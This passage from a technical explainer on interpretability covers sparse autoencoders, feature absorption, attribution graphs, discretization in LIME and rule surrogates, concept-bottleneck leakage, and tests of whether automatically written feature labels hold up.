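A small estimated gap is weak evidence of faithfulness. The estimate compares only how grainy two maps are, so a method could move the bright area from the dog to the grass behind it without creating a gap. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, even though it can badly mispredict the effect of larger changes, as in the one-input example. A large gap shows that a method has changed the map considerably, but whether that makes the map misleading depends on whether the reader wants to know about tiny changes to the image or larger ones.

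## Sparse dictionaries of a network's internal features

A description of what happens inside a network can also be sparse. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lists the dictionary entries that are active for each token, and people label an entry by looking at the texts that activate it. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activations might combine "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

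The dictionary has to be large because networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, a phenomenon researchers call superposition. A list of 2,000 numbers has room for only 2,000 directions at right angles to one another. If a network uses more, some overlap, and a measurement along one direction picks up traces of others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, explain that this interference does little harm when few features are active at once. SAEs also depend on few features being active at once.

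### From activations to a list and back

An SAE first computes a score for every dictionary entry. A selection rule $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the remaining entries:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=Dz+b$$

As before, $z$ holds the features' amounts and the columns of $D$ are their directions.

Suppose the activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three entries, with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The activation $(3,4)$ is five times the third direction. If each score measures how far the activation extends along a direction, the scores are 3, 4 and 5, and the first two are nonzero only because their directions overlap with the third. A threshold of 4.5 keeps only the third entry, and the decoder rebuilds $(3,4)$ exactly. A threshold of 3.5 keeps the second entry too, and the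 reconstruction becomes $(3,8)$.

Training adjusts the encoder, the thresholds and the dictionary together. For a JumpReLU SAE, the usual objective is to minimize

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_0$$

where $\lVert z\rVert_0$ is the number of active features. Its average over many tokens is the SAE's L0. An L0 of 50 means that the average token gets a list of 50 items. Raising $\lambda$ makes each active feature more expensive and lowers L0. TopK SAEs need no such penalty. A variant called BatchTopK keeps the largest amounts across a whole batch of tokens, so the limit $k$ holds only on average and some tokens get longer lists than others.

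### Fidelity at different depths

A larger L0 generally gives a more accurate reconstruction and a longer list of active features. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this for two diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several steps. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 entries at six depths and six levels of sparsity. On the model LLaDA-8B, variance explained rose steadily with L0 at every depth. Deeper layers usually needed a larger L0 to reach the same variance explained, and very sparse SAEs disturbed the model's predictions more in those layers. However, their formula for variance explained doesn't subtract the mean activation, so differences in the size of that mean could account for part of the difference between layers.

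In early layers, some very sparse SAEs improved the diffusion models' predictions. Such an SAE is useful, but it still departs from the original model, because it corrects some of the model's mistakes instead of describing the computation that led to them.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* that variance explained can miss differences that affect a model's predictions. On Qwen3-1.7B, raising L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions. The later layers evidently use some details that contribute little to total variance.

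Their results also complicate the claim that deeper layers are more sensitive. They applied SAEs to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Recovery of the model's performance was good in the first two layers, much worse in the next few, and then improved gradually through the final layer.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, found an even stronger trend in the same direction on Llama-3-8B. They replaced the activations at one layer with a reconstruction from 64 features and let the model continue. The original model's loss was 5.29 bits per token. The table shows the loss with the reconstruction and how often the most likely next token stayed the same.

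| Layer | Loss with SAE (bits) | Same top token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 15.15 | 0.0% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 14.7% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 36.2% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 46.6% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 49.6% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 67.0% |

The trend is only partly due to early errors having more layers in which to grow. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tracked the errors through later layers and found that those from layers 4 and 8 were already substantial near the start and grew sharply within one or two layers, while those from layers 24 to 30 started small and stayed fairly stable.

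The SAEs in this experiment normally keep 192 features, so cutting them to 64 probably made the results worse, perhaps more at some layers than others. Results for GPT-2 Small varied much less with depth. These results don't support a general rule about depth, so an analyst has to measure fidelity at the layer they are studying.

### What the remainder contains

The remainder of an SAE is the difference $x-\hat x$. Some of it probably consists of features that the dictionary lacks. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, recount that Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but researchers found features for only about 60% of them in a dictionary with 34 million entries.

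Engels, Riggs and Tegmark tested how much structure the remainder has in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They fitted a linear formula that predicts the error from the original activation:

$$\min_{B,\,c}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (x-\hat x)-(Bx+c)\rVert^2$$

The formula predicted about half of the error, as one would expect if the dictionary were missing features. If it has no entry for a direction $d$ of length one, at right angles to all the others, the SAE leaves out the part of $x$ along $d$, which is $(d\cdot x)\,d$, a linear function of $x$.

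But a linearly predictable error doesn't prove that features are missing. An SAE that reconstructs every activation $x$ as $0.9x$ has an error of $0.1x$, which is perfectly predictable from $x$ even if the dictionary is complete. Some SAEs shrink their reconstructions this way because their training penalizes large feature activations.

The part of the error that a linear formula couldn't predict seemed to differ from the rest. Engels and colleagues found fewer unlearned features in it, so adding more dictionary entries of the same kind may do little to remove it. It still accounted for a proportional share of the damage to the language model's predictions.

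O'Neill and colleagues tried to reduce the remainder by training SAEs on a narrower subject, using the activations of two Gemma-2 models for about 195,000 medical questions and answers. They compared these SAEs with general-purpose ones from Gemma Scope. At every L0, the medical SAEs explained roughly 15–20% more variance. Their remainder was also smaller and less linearly predictable, which suggests that the general dictionaries lacked medical features. The new features included "infectious mononucleosis" and "taste sensations".

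This resembles the gain from fitting a surrogate to a smaller region of inputs. The dictionary has the same number of entries and fewer subjects to cover, but the explanation applies only to medical text.

A sparse autoencoder with low reconstruction error can rebuild a model's activations, but its dictionary entries may not match the features the model uses. A dictionary of wrong features can even have a lower error than a dictionary of the right ones. The measurements by O'Neill and colleagues therefore don't establish their conclusion that sparse autoencoders of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires.

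### Wrong features from a low L0

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made artificial activations by adding up known directions. This let them compare the SAE's dictionary with the correct one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest example has five features, two of which are active on average. One of the five tends to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started an SAE at the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that dictionary, and the entries for the other four features each took on some of the feature they tended to occur with.

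When they reversed the correlation, so that the first feature tended to be absent when another was present, the four entries each included a negative component of the first feature. They suggest that a feature for French poetry could similarly acquire a nonsensical negative component of Harry Potter. Requiring entries to be used in nonnegative amounts doesn't prevent this, because the negative numbers are in the dictionary's directions.

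A version of their proof shows why mixing helps the SAE. Suppose 40% of tokens activate "animal" alone, 40% activate both "animal" and "dog", and the rest activate neither. Each active feature has a value of 1, the two directions are at right angles, and the SAE may use only one feature per token.

With the correct dictionary, the SAE rebuilds "animal" perfectly when it occurs alone. When both features are active, the SAE has to omit one, which gives a squared error of 1. The average error is $0.4\times1=0.4$.

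Now let the first entry point in a mixed direction, with 0.6 parts "animal" and 0.4 parts "dog". The SAE now makes an error of about 0.308 when "animal" occurs alone, but only 0.077 when both are present. The average is

$$0.4\times0.308+0.4\times0.077\approx0.154$$

which is less than half the error of the correct dictionary. The proof keeps the second entry fixed at "dog". If that entry can change too, the SAE can do even better, with one entry for "animal" alone and another for "animal and dog together". The error is then zero, although no single entry is active whenever "animal" is present.

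Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend the proof to any number of features. If some inputs have more active features than the SAE may use, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, and a small change toward mixing features reduces the error. The proof assumes a simplified SAE that uses the same weights to encode and decode and has no bias terms.

The simplified SAE doesn't fully match the experiments. In the proof, mixing in a positive amount of the omitted feature always helps if the two features sometimes occur together. In the experiments, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. The constants probably cause this difference. As in the example of LIME and the spam filter, a constant can absorb the average effect of whatever the list omits, so the entries pick up only the correlated part.

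### Why plots of sparsity against reconstruction mislead

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. They count a design as better if it has lower error at the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this practice on artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average.

With an L0 of 11, the trained SAE learned the true features. With an L0 of 5, mixing affected every entry in its dictionary, yet its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary when that was also limited to five active features on average. The trained SAE had the lower error at every plotted L0 below 11. A plot of error against L0 would therefore make a training method that always found the true features look worse than existing methods.

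The toy surrogate $5x_1$ had the same fault, because it matched the model's outputs by assigning the effect of $x_2$ to $x_1$. A limit on length favors fits that combine several things into one item.

An L0 that was too high also produced wrong features, but with an L0 of 18, many entries were still correct. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training with an L0 of 20 and lowered it to 11, the SAE still found the true features, but when they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many entries stayed wrong.

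For real models they propose a warning sign that doesn't require knowing the true features. If several entries have absorbed some of the same feature, their directions will be more alike. They therefore average the absolute cosine over all pairs of dictionary directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i,d_j)\right|$$

where $h$ is the number of entries. On the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose steeply when L0 fell below about 200. Tests of how well a few SAE features can detect known properties of a text also gave their best results near that point.

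Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is about 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they looked up had an L0 below 100. This is good evidence that many SAEs are too sparse, but the exact figure is uncertain. Some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range, and one SAE with an L0 of 750 seemed too sparse for some features and too dense for others. The correct L0 also depends on the dictionary, and was about 7.6 instead of 11 when the dictionary had only 25 entries for the 50 artificial features.

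If the estimate is roughly right, an accurate list has a couple of hundred items per token, far more than anyone will read. It would be safer to train the SAE with the larger L0 and display only the ten most active features than to train it to produce a readable list. The displayed list would still be incomplete, but omitting the other features would not change what the displayed ones mean.

### Feature absorption

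A second kind of error, feature absorption, can occur even if the L0 is high enough. A specific feature takes over cases that a general feature should cover, as when a feature for dogs activates in place of a feature for animals.

With the correct dictionary and no limit on the number of features, a token about a dog activates both "animal" and "dog". The average number of active features is $0.4\times1+0.4\times2=1.2$. The SAE can lower this average by including "animal" in the direction of the "dog" entry and changing the score for the "animal" entry to the amount of "animal" minus the amount of "dog". That score is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, so the "animal" entry does not activate on dogs.

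The reconstruction is still perfect, and the average number of active features falls to 0.8. Training favors the second dictionary because the objective penalizes every active feature. A fidelity score based on reconstruction can't reveal the problem, because there is no reconstruction error.

Chanin and colleagues named the effect absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using features for the first letter of a word. One SAE feature responded to words that begin with S but not to "short", which had its own feature. O'Neill and colleagues note that absorption lowers the general feature's recall, meaning that it misses some of the cases its label describes.

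These exceptions are hard to notice because people usually label a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly. If those texts all mention animals, "animal" looks like the right label. Finding the exception requires looking for texts about animals that don't activate the feature. If dogs make up 5% of the animals in the test, the feature still has a recall of 95%, which most people would consider excellent, but an analyst who used it to find every mention of an animal would miss all the dogs.

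Comparing the entries' directions can help. In the example, the "dog" entry points halfway between the two original directions, so its cosine with "animal" is 0.71, whereas the correct entries have a cosine of 0. In a real model, however, related features may overlap for other reasons.

A larger dictionary may not fix the problem, since it has room for more specific entries. He et al. found that, on the attention outputs of Qwen3-1.7B, a dictionary of about 65,000 entries preserved the model's performance less consistently than one of 16,000 at the same L0. They suggested absorption as one possible cause but did not test it.

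### Attribution graphs and error nodes

An SAE lists the features at one point in a network but doesn't show how they affect later features. Researchers can show this with a transcoder, which uses sparse features to imitate the computation of part of a layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a version of this method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). In their version, each feature is computed from the activations at one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

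Researchers replaced all of a model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, with sparse dictionary features. For a small 18-layer language model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. Errors from one layer feed into the next, so they can build up.

To build an attribution graph, a diagram for one particular prompt, researchers add corrections to the replacement model. At each layer and token, an error node contains the difference between the original output and the reconstruction. Researchers also fix the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on the others, at its values from the original run. With these corrections, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence of the features' quality, because the error nodes would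 produce it even if the features were useless.

The graph has nodes for the prompt tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. An arrow shows how much one node contributes directly to another. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, because the method can't trace what produced the errors.

Suppose features supply 75% of the direct input to an output, and an error node supplies the other 25%. If those features also get 25% of their own input from error nodes, only $0.75\times0.75\approx56\%$ of the output's input can be traced back two steps without reaching an error node. A long chain of features can therefore be much less complete than any single step in it.

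Even for a short prompt, the full graph is too large to read. Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each node influences the output, directly or through other nodes, and remove the nodes with the least influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and keeps about 80% of the influence. They then group related features by hand.

The graph therefore leaves out two things. Error nodes represent what the dictionary could not express, and a reader can see their size. Pruned features are in the dictionary, but the diagram doesn't show them. Many small contributions can add up, as the eighteen weak words did in the spam filter, so the total influence of the pruned nodes should appear next to the diagram.

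Some gaps appear in neither place. Since the attention pattern is fixed, the graph can't show why the model attended to one word instead of another. The graph also doesn't show absorption. If the "dog" entry has absorbed "animal", the graph for a sentence about a dog will have no "animal" node, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the general concept. The companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried.

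### Certifying an SAE

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal propose a test of whether an SAE preserves enough of a model's predictive behavior to support conclusions about the model. They put the reconstruction at one layer in place of the original activations and use the results to calculate an upper limit on the original model's average loss. Without the allowance for sampling error, the bound is

$$R(M)\;\le\;\underbrace{R(h)}_{\text{loss with the SAE}}+\underbrace{\epsilon}_{\text{loss gap}}+\underbrace{\Delta\,\eta}_{\text{unfamiliar features}}$$

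The loss gap $\epsilon$ is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with the SAE. The rate $\eta$ measures how often new text needs a dictionary entry that did not occur in a large earlier sample of text. The factor $\Delta$ is the largest difference in loss that could result, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. Averaging each of the model's predictions with a uniform guess over all tokens keeps the loss finite.

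The SAE passes if the bound is lower than the loss from uniform guessing, which is 16.97 bits. At layer 30, the three terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05, for a total of 7.17. At layer 16, they are 10.72, 5.45 and 0.88. The total of 17.05 is 0.08 bits too high, and that layer would fail however large the test set was. Layers 4, 8 and 12 fail by more, and layers 20 to 30 pass if the test set is large enough.

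More active features make the test easier to pass. In a stricter version of the test at layer 30, the SAE needed about 774,000 text samples to pass with 16 active features, 61,000 with 32, 5,000 with 64 and 1,000 with 128.

Passing is a weak guarantee, and the separate terms are more informative than whether a layer passes. The loss with the SAE is roughly the original loss plus the gap, so the bound counts the gap twice. With an original loss of 5.29 bits, an SAE could increase the loss by up to about 5.8 bits and still pass, if unfamiliar features were rare. Layer 20 passes with a gap of 3.45 bits, which means that the probability of the correct token typically falls by a factor of about 11. The model's top prediction stays the same only 36% of the time.

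The result also depends on the kind of text. The familiar features came from ordinary English web pages. The SAEs for all three models tested still passed when random tokens replaced 15% of the words, but failed on completely random sequences. For Llama-3-8B, the sample used to collect the features also had to be large. After 280,000 tokens, about 25% of new samples needed an unfamiliar feature, compared with 0.3% after 2.24 million.

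When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal excluded every feature that had occurred fewer than 50 times, 89% of new samples needed at least one excluded feature. The bound uses the worst-case loss for all those samples, which makes it useless. It is far too pessimistic here, since the average loss with the SAE rose only from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits. But the average can't show whether a rare feature mattered greatly in a few cases.

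Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that their certificate doesn't cover the meaning of individual features. They checked that the features' identities matter for reconstruction by keeping the amounts but assigning them to randomly chosen entries, and the loss gap grew substantially for all three models. But the gap would also grow for a dictionary of mixed features, because its amounts also belong to particular directions.

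Other common tests have a similar weakness. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. An SAE with too low an L0 can rebuild activations better than the correct dictionary does, so it could also receive the better certificate.

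## Bins, clusters, rules and verbal labels

Even a short list is hard to use if it contains entries like "debts equal to 37.4% of income", so many explanations use "high debt" instead. This is discretization, which replaces every value in a category with a single value. Analysts apply it to single inputs and to whole lists of activations. A verbal label for a network feature is also a kind of discretization, because the label either fits a text or doesn't, while the feature can be active to different degrees.

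### What bins cost

Suppose a model's output rises in a straight line, $f(x)=sx$, and the inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of the output is then $s^2/12$. An analyst cuts the range into $b$ equal bins and describes each by its average output, which is the best single value for it. Within a bin, the inputs lie evenly over a width of $1/b$, so the variance that remains is $s^2/(12b^2)$. The unexplained share is

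$$\frac{s^2/(12b^2)}{s^2/12}=\frac{1}{b^2}$$

Two bins lose 25% of the variance, four lose 6.25% and ten lose 1%, whatever the slope.

The loss can be much larger if an input is unevenly distributed, as incomes are, with their long upper tail. If the input follows an exponential distribution, four bins with equal numbers of people leave about 26% of its variance unexplained. Nearly all of that loss is in the top bin, which for incomes would group comfortable people with very rich ones.

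Bins also create false jumps. Suppose predicted risk rises evenly from 0 to 0.40 as debt goes from 0% to 100% of income. An explanation with four equal bins gives risks of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35. The model predicts risks of 0.196 and 0.204 for applicants with debts of 49% and 51%, but the explanation gives 0.15 and 0.25. An applicant with debts of 26%, whose predicted risk is 0.104, gets the same 0.15 as the applicant at 49%.

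With $b$ bins, each jump is $1/b$ of the whole effect, so the jumps shrink more slowly than the unexplained variance as $b$ grows. Ten bins explain 99% of the variance, but each jump is still a tenth of the effect. Binning loses no faithfulness if the model's output changes only at the bin boundaries. For example, if the output of the lender's model changes only at 50%, two bins describe it exactly.

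### LIME's quartiles

For tabular data, LIME creates present-or-absent units by dividing each numeric input into bins, by default four quartiles with equal numbers of training cases. A unit is present in an altered copy if the copy's value falls in the same bin as the original's. The reader sees a coefficient for a statement such as "debt between 25% and 50%".

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, derived the values that these coefficients approach as the number of copies grows, if LIME keeps all the inputs. For a linear model with slope $\lambda_j$ for input $j$, and $p$ bins, the coefficient is

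$$\beta_j=\lambda_j\Big(m_{b^*}-\frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b\ne b^*}m_b\Big)$$

where $m_b$ is the average sampled value in bin $b$, and $b^*$ is the bin that contains the original. The coefficient is proportional to the slope, and an input that the model ignores gets zero. But it compares one bin with the average of the others, so it also depends on where the bins lie.

If the slope is 1 and the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the four bins have coefficients of −50, −16.7, 16.7 and 50. Inputs of 49 and 51 therefore get coefficients with opposite signs, although raising either input by one unit raises the output by one. Inputs of 26 and 49 get identical explanations.

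With five bins, an input of 51 falls in the middle one, and its coefficient is zero whatever the slope. Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect in a linear model with ten inputs, where going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero. They object that changing the bins should not erase a feature that the model uses.

By SHAP's standard, zero is a better score for an input of 51 than the 16.7 from four bins. For a linear model, SHAP multiplies the slope by the input's distance from the average, which gives 1 here. It would be a mistake to read either coefficient as the slope. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) points out that discretization removes the obvious link between LIME's coefficients and the model's gradient.

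Binning also makes LIME's explanations less local. LIME weights each copy by how many of its inputs fall in a different bin from the original's, so a value just across a boundary counts the same as one at the far end of the range. With the default settings that Garreau and von Luxburg describe, a copy that differs in every bin still has about half the weight of one that matches in all of them. They tested LIME on a tree model of two inputs that was flat except for one bump. For a point far from the bump but lined up with it along one axis, LIME gave an input a large coefficient even though the model was flat around that point. They expect fewer such artifacts when there are many inputs, because points line up less often.

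Users can choose more bins or turn binning off. Without binning, LIME's results are close to those of gradient-based methods, but the explanation no longer includes a range of values.

### Decision trees and rule lists

A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests and gives the same output for every input that reaches the same leaf. A surrogate tree is therefore a set of bins whose boundaries the analyst fits to the model. *ReasonX* (2026) expresses the path to each leaf as a rule, such as "if debt is above 40% and income is below $30,000, refuse". It also gives each leaf a fidelity score, the estimated probability that the model agrees with the tree on inputs that reach that leaf. An applicant can learn more from their leaf's score than from a single score for the whole tree.

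The size of a tree grows quickly with the number of inputs that matter. Suppose a model adds up the linear effects of ten independent, uniformly distributed inputs, all equally important. A tree that splits each input's range in half needs $2^{10}=1{,}024$ leaves and still fails to explain 25% of the variance. Splitting each range into quarters reduces the unexplained share to 6.25% but takes more than a million leaves.

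*RuleMatrix* (2018) measured this trade-off for rule lists that imitated a neural network with four hidden layers. In a rule list, each rule applies only if no earlier one does. On all three datasets, fitting the list to more sampled inputs generally raised its fidelity but made it much longer. As a compromise, *RuleMatrix* proposes increasing the sample until fidelity is good or the list passes a limit such as 60 rules. A 60-rule list is still a lot to read, since someone whose case falls under rule 40 has to check that the first 39 don't apply.

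*NN2Rules* (2022) converts a neural network into rules that agree with it on every input. The first few rules account for most of the fidelity, so a shortened list can score well but may be wrong for the less common cases that the later rules cover.

A random forest or a boosted model can also be converted into a single tree with no loss, because its output already changes in steps. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a proof by Vidal and Schiffer that every such model has an equivalent tree of minimal size. Even that tree may be too large to read. Checking whether a given tree is equivalent to the model is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

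Hard thresholds are a poor fit for smooth models. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) used small trees as local surrogates for neural networks of increasing depth. The fidelity of ordinary trees leveled off or fell once the networks had more than two or three layers. Trees with soft splits, which send an input partly down both branches, stayed more accurate. But the main reason to show people a tree is that a single path explains each prediction, and a soft tree has no such path.

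### Discrete codes inside a network

Clustering replaces a whole list of activations with a single category, as binning does with one number, which explains the large reconstruction errors of k-means. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, used a less drastic version that replaces the activation at each chosen point in a network with the sum of the $k$ most similar vectors, or codes, from a learned codebook. Unlike an SAE feature, which can vary in strength, a code is either on or off. With a codebook of 10,000 codes and $k=1$, at most about 13 bits of information get through for each token.

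They then trained the whole network further to work with the codes, so any loss appears in the network's performance. Training only the codes, with the original weights fixed, gave much worse results.

One test used number sequences from a machine with 100 states, each of which could lead to ten others. A small transformer saw the sequences digit by digit and had to continue them. The table shows how often it predicted the next digit correctly and how often it moved between states in a way the machine allows. Codebook sizes also varied.

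| Where the codes are | Active codes ($k$) | Correct digits | Valid moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | | 46.4% | 96.8% |
| Attention | 1 | 46.3% | 96.4% |
| Attention and MLP | 1 | 45.3% | 63.7% |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 46.0% | 76.3% |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 46.3% | 91.5% |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 46.4% | 95.8% |

With one code at every point, digit accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, but a third of the valid moves disappeared. Digit accuracy is a poor measure here because the next state is random, so even a perfect model often predicts the wrong digit.

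The codes in that most restricted network were easy to interpret. Codes for particular states identified those states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. When Tamkin and colleagues swapped one state's codes for another's, the network's predictions changed to match the new state.

Using eight codes per attention head lowered the next-token accuracy of a 410-million-parameter language model, trained on Wikipedia articles, from 50.5% to 46.7%. An ordinary model about 60% smaller, with 160 million parameters, reached 46.8%. With 64 codes per head, the larger model's accuracy was 48.4%.

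A newer design, the natural language autoencoder, uses English as the code. One part describes an activation, and another rebuilds the activation from that description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses the danger of descriptions that help the rebuilding part but people can't understand. Even a clear description that allows a good reconstruction may only identify the activation, without explaining what it does in the model.

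### Hard and soft concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "high-grade tumor", and then predicts its answer from those concepts. People can inspect and correct the concepts. Each concept has a graded score, usually a probability, in a soft bottleneck and a yes-or-no value in a hard one.

Soft scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. Suppose the model scores high-grade tumors 0.9 if the cancer has spread and 0.8 if it hasn't. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept is perfectly accurate, yet the rest of the model can use the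 difference to choose a treatment. A doctor who corrects 0.8 to 1 because the tumor is clearly high-grade may unknowingly switch the patient to the treatment for cancer that has spread.

Parisini and colleagues call this leakage and define it with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A concept leaks information about the answer $Y$ if

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

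so that the predicted concept $\hat C_i$ reveals more about the answer than the true concept $C_i$ does. A concept can also leak information about other concepts. In one experiment, the right answer was "yes" whenever at least one of two concepts was present. When training put little weight on getting the concepts right, the scores for the first concept looked more like the answer than like the concept.

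Checking the concepts' accuracy won't reveal such leaks. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model whose score for "young" encoded the name of a basketball team, which the model then used to predict "male".

Hard bottlenecks block this route by rounding each concept to yes or no. Parisini and colleagues' version also trains the concepts separately from the answer, because a network could otherwise encode extra information in a few wrong yes-or-no values. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls the rounding an "ad-hoc" information bottleneck, since it limits how much information passes without controlling which information passes.

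Rounding concept scores to yes or no may reduce accuracy. Suppose 30 of 100 patients with high-grade tumors have cancer that has spread, and no other concept distinguishes them. A hard model must recommend the same treatment for all 100, so it will be wrong for at least 30. Adding "has spread" as a concept would be better than letting that information leak. But rounding also discards real uncertainty, because scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes".

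*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage of information about the answer in several designs, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and a design that represents each concept by a vector scored 0.098. Another design scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such bypasses as a form of leakage. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the answer depends on the concepts.

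### Labels that describe only the strongest activations

Feature labels, which language models now usually write, are based on a feature's strongest activations and may not fit its weaker ones. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature whose strongest activations concern nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones seem to concern international conflict in general. Another feature responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle, but also to other uses of "shuttle" and to an aircraft carrier named Enterprise.

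A single label can fail to describe even a feature's strongest activations. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) sorts texts from the top 1% of a feature's activations into five clusters and labels each cluster. A GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier researchers thought might have a single meaning responded to quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, among other things.

PRISM tests each label by generating new texts from it and checking whether they activate the feature more than ordinary texts do. The score is an AUC, so 0.5 is chance. The best of a feature's five labels averaged 0.85, but the best of five labels taken from other features reached 0.65, because picking the best of several raises the score. The average over all five labels was 0.65, compared with 0.52 for labels from other features. The labels contain information, but a typical one predicts activation only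 modestly well.

A label can be too broad or too narrow, and each fault needs its own test. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that texts generated from a label that is too broad often fail to activate the feature, while a label that is too narrow fails to match texts known to activate the feature. In their review of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) count a label as weakly supported if the only evidence for it is a selection of activating texts. Stronger evidence includes near misses, which are texts that resemble the label's subject but shouldn't activate the feature.

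### Do labels predict when a feature activates?

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for features that stay inactive on texts where people would expect them to activate. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 activating texts, but no label for the feature, and asked it to write ten similar texts. Of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

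In a blinded check, people rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from real examples, and gave 83% of the real examples the same rating, so the failures weren't due to flaws in the new texts. About 6% of features is a small share, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded nearly 80% of the dictionary's features because they were rare or failed on shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries.

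Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether labels hold across languages. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert between them without changing a word. For 300 sentences, Karne selected SAE features of Gemma-3-27B whose labels described content and that responded to both the English original and a reworded Russian version. The table shows how often those features failed to respond to other versions of the same sentence.

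| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

For instance, a feature labeled "Olympic athletes" did not activate on a sentence about a Polish skier when the sentence was written in Serbian Cyrillic. Labels from two different language models showed the same pattern, so the features are probably at fault. The labels were largely accurate for the texts that activated the features most.

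The gap between English and Serbian partly results from the method, because Karne chose features that already worked in English and Russian. Karne also checked only the last token of each sentence, so a feature that responded earlier counted as a miss. The gap between the two Serbian alphabets is more convincing, because neither problem easily explains it. An overseer who used a feature labeled "violent content" as an alarm could not tell from the label that it works less well in some alphabets.

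### Do labels predict what a feature causes?

A label can perfectly predict when a feature activates and still be wrong about the feature's effect. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. The feature therefore seems to promote phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", a role that neither observation would reveal alone.

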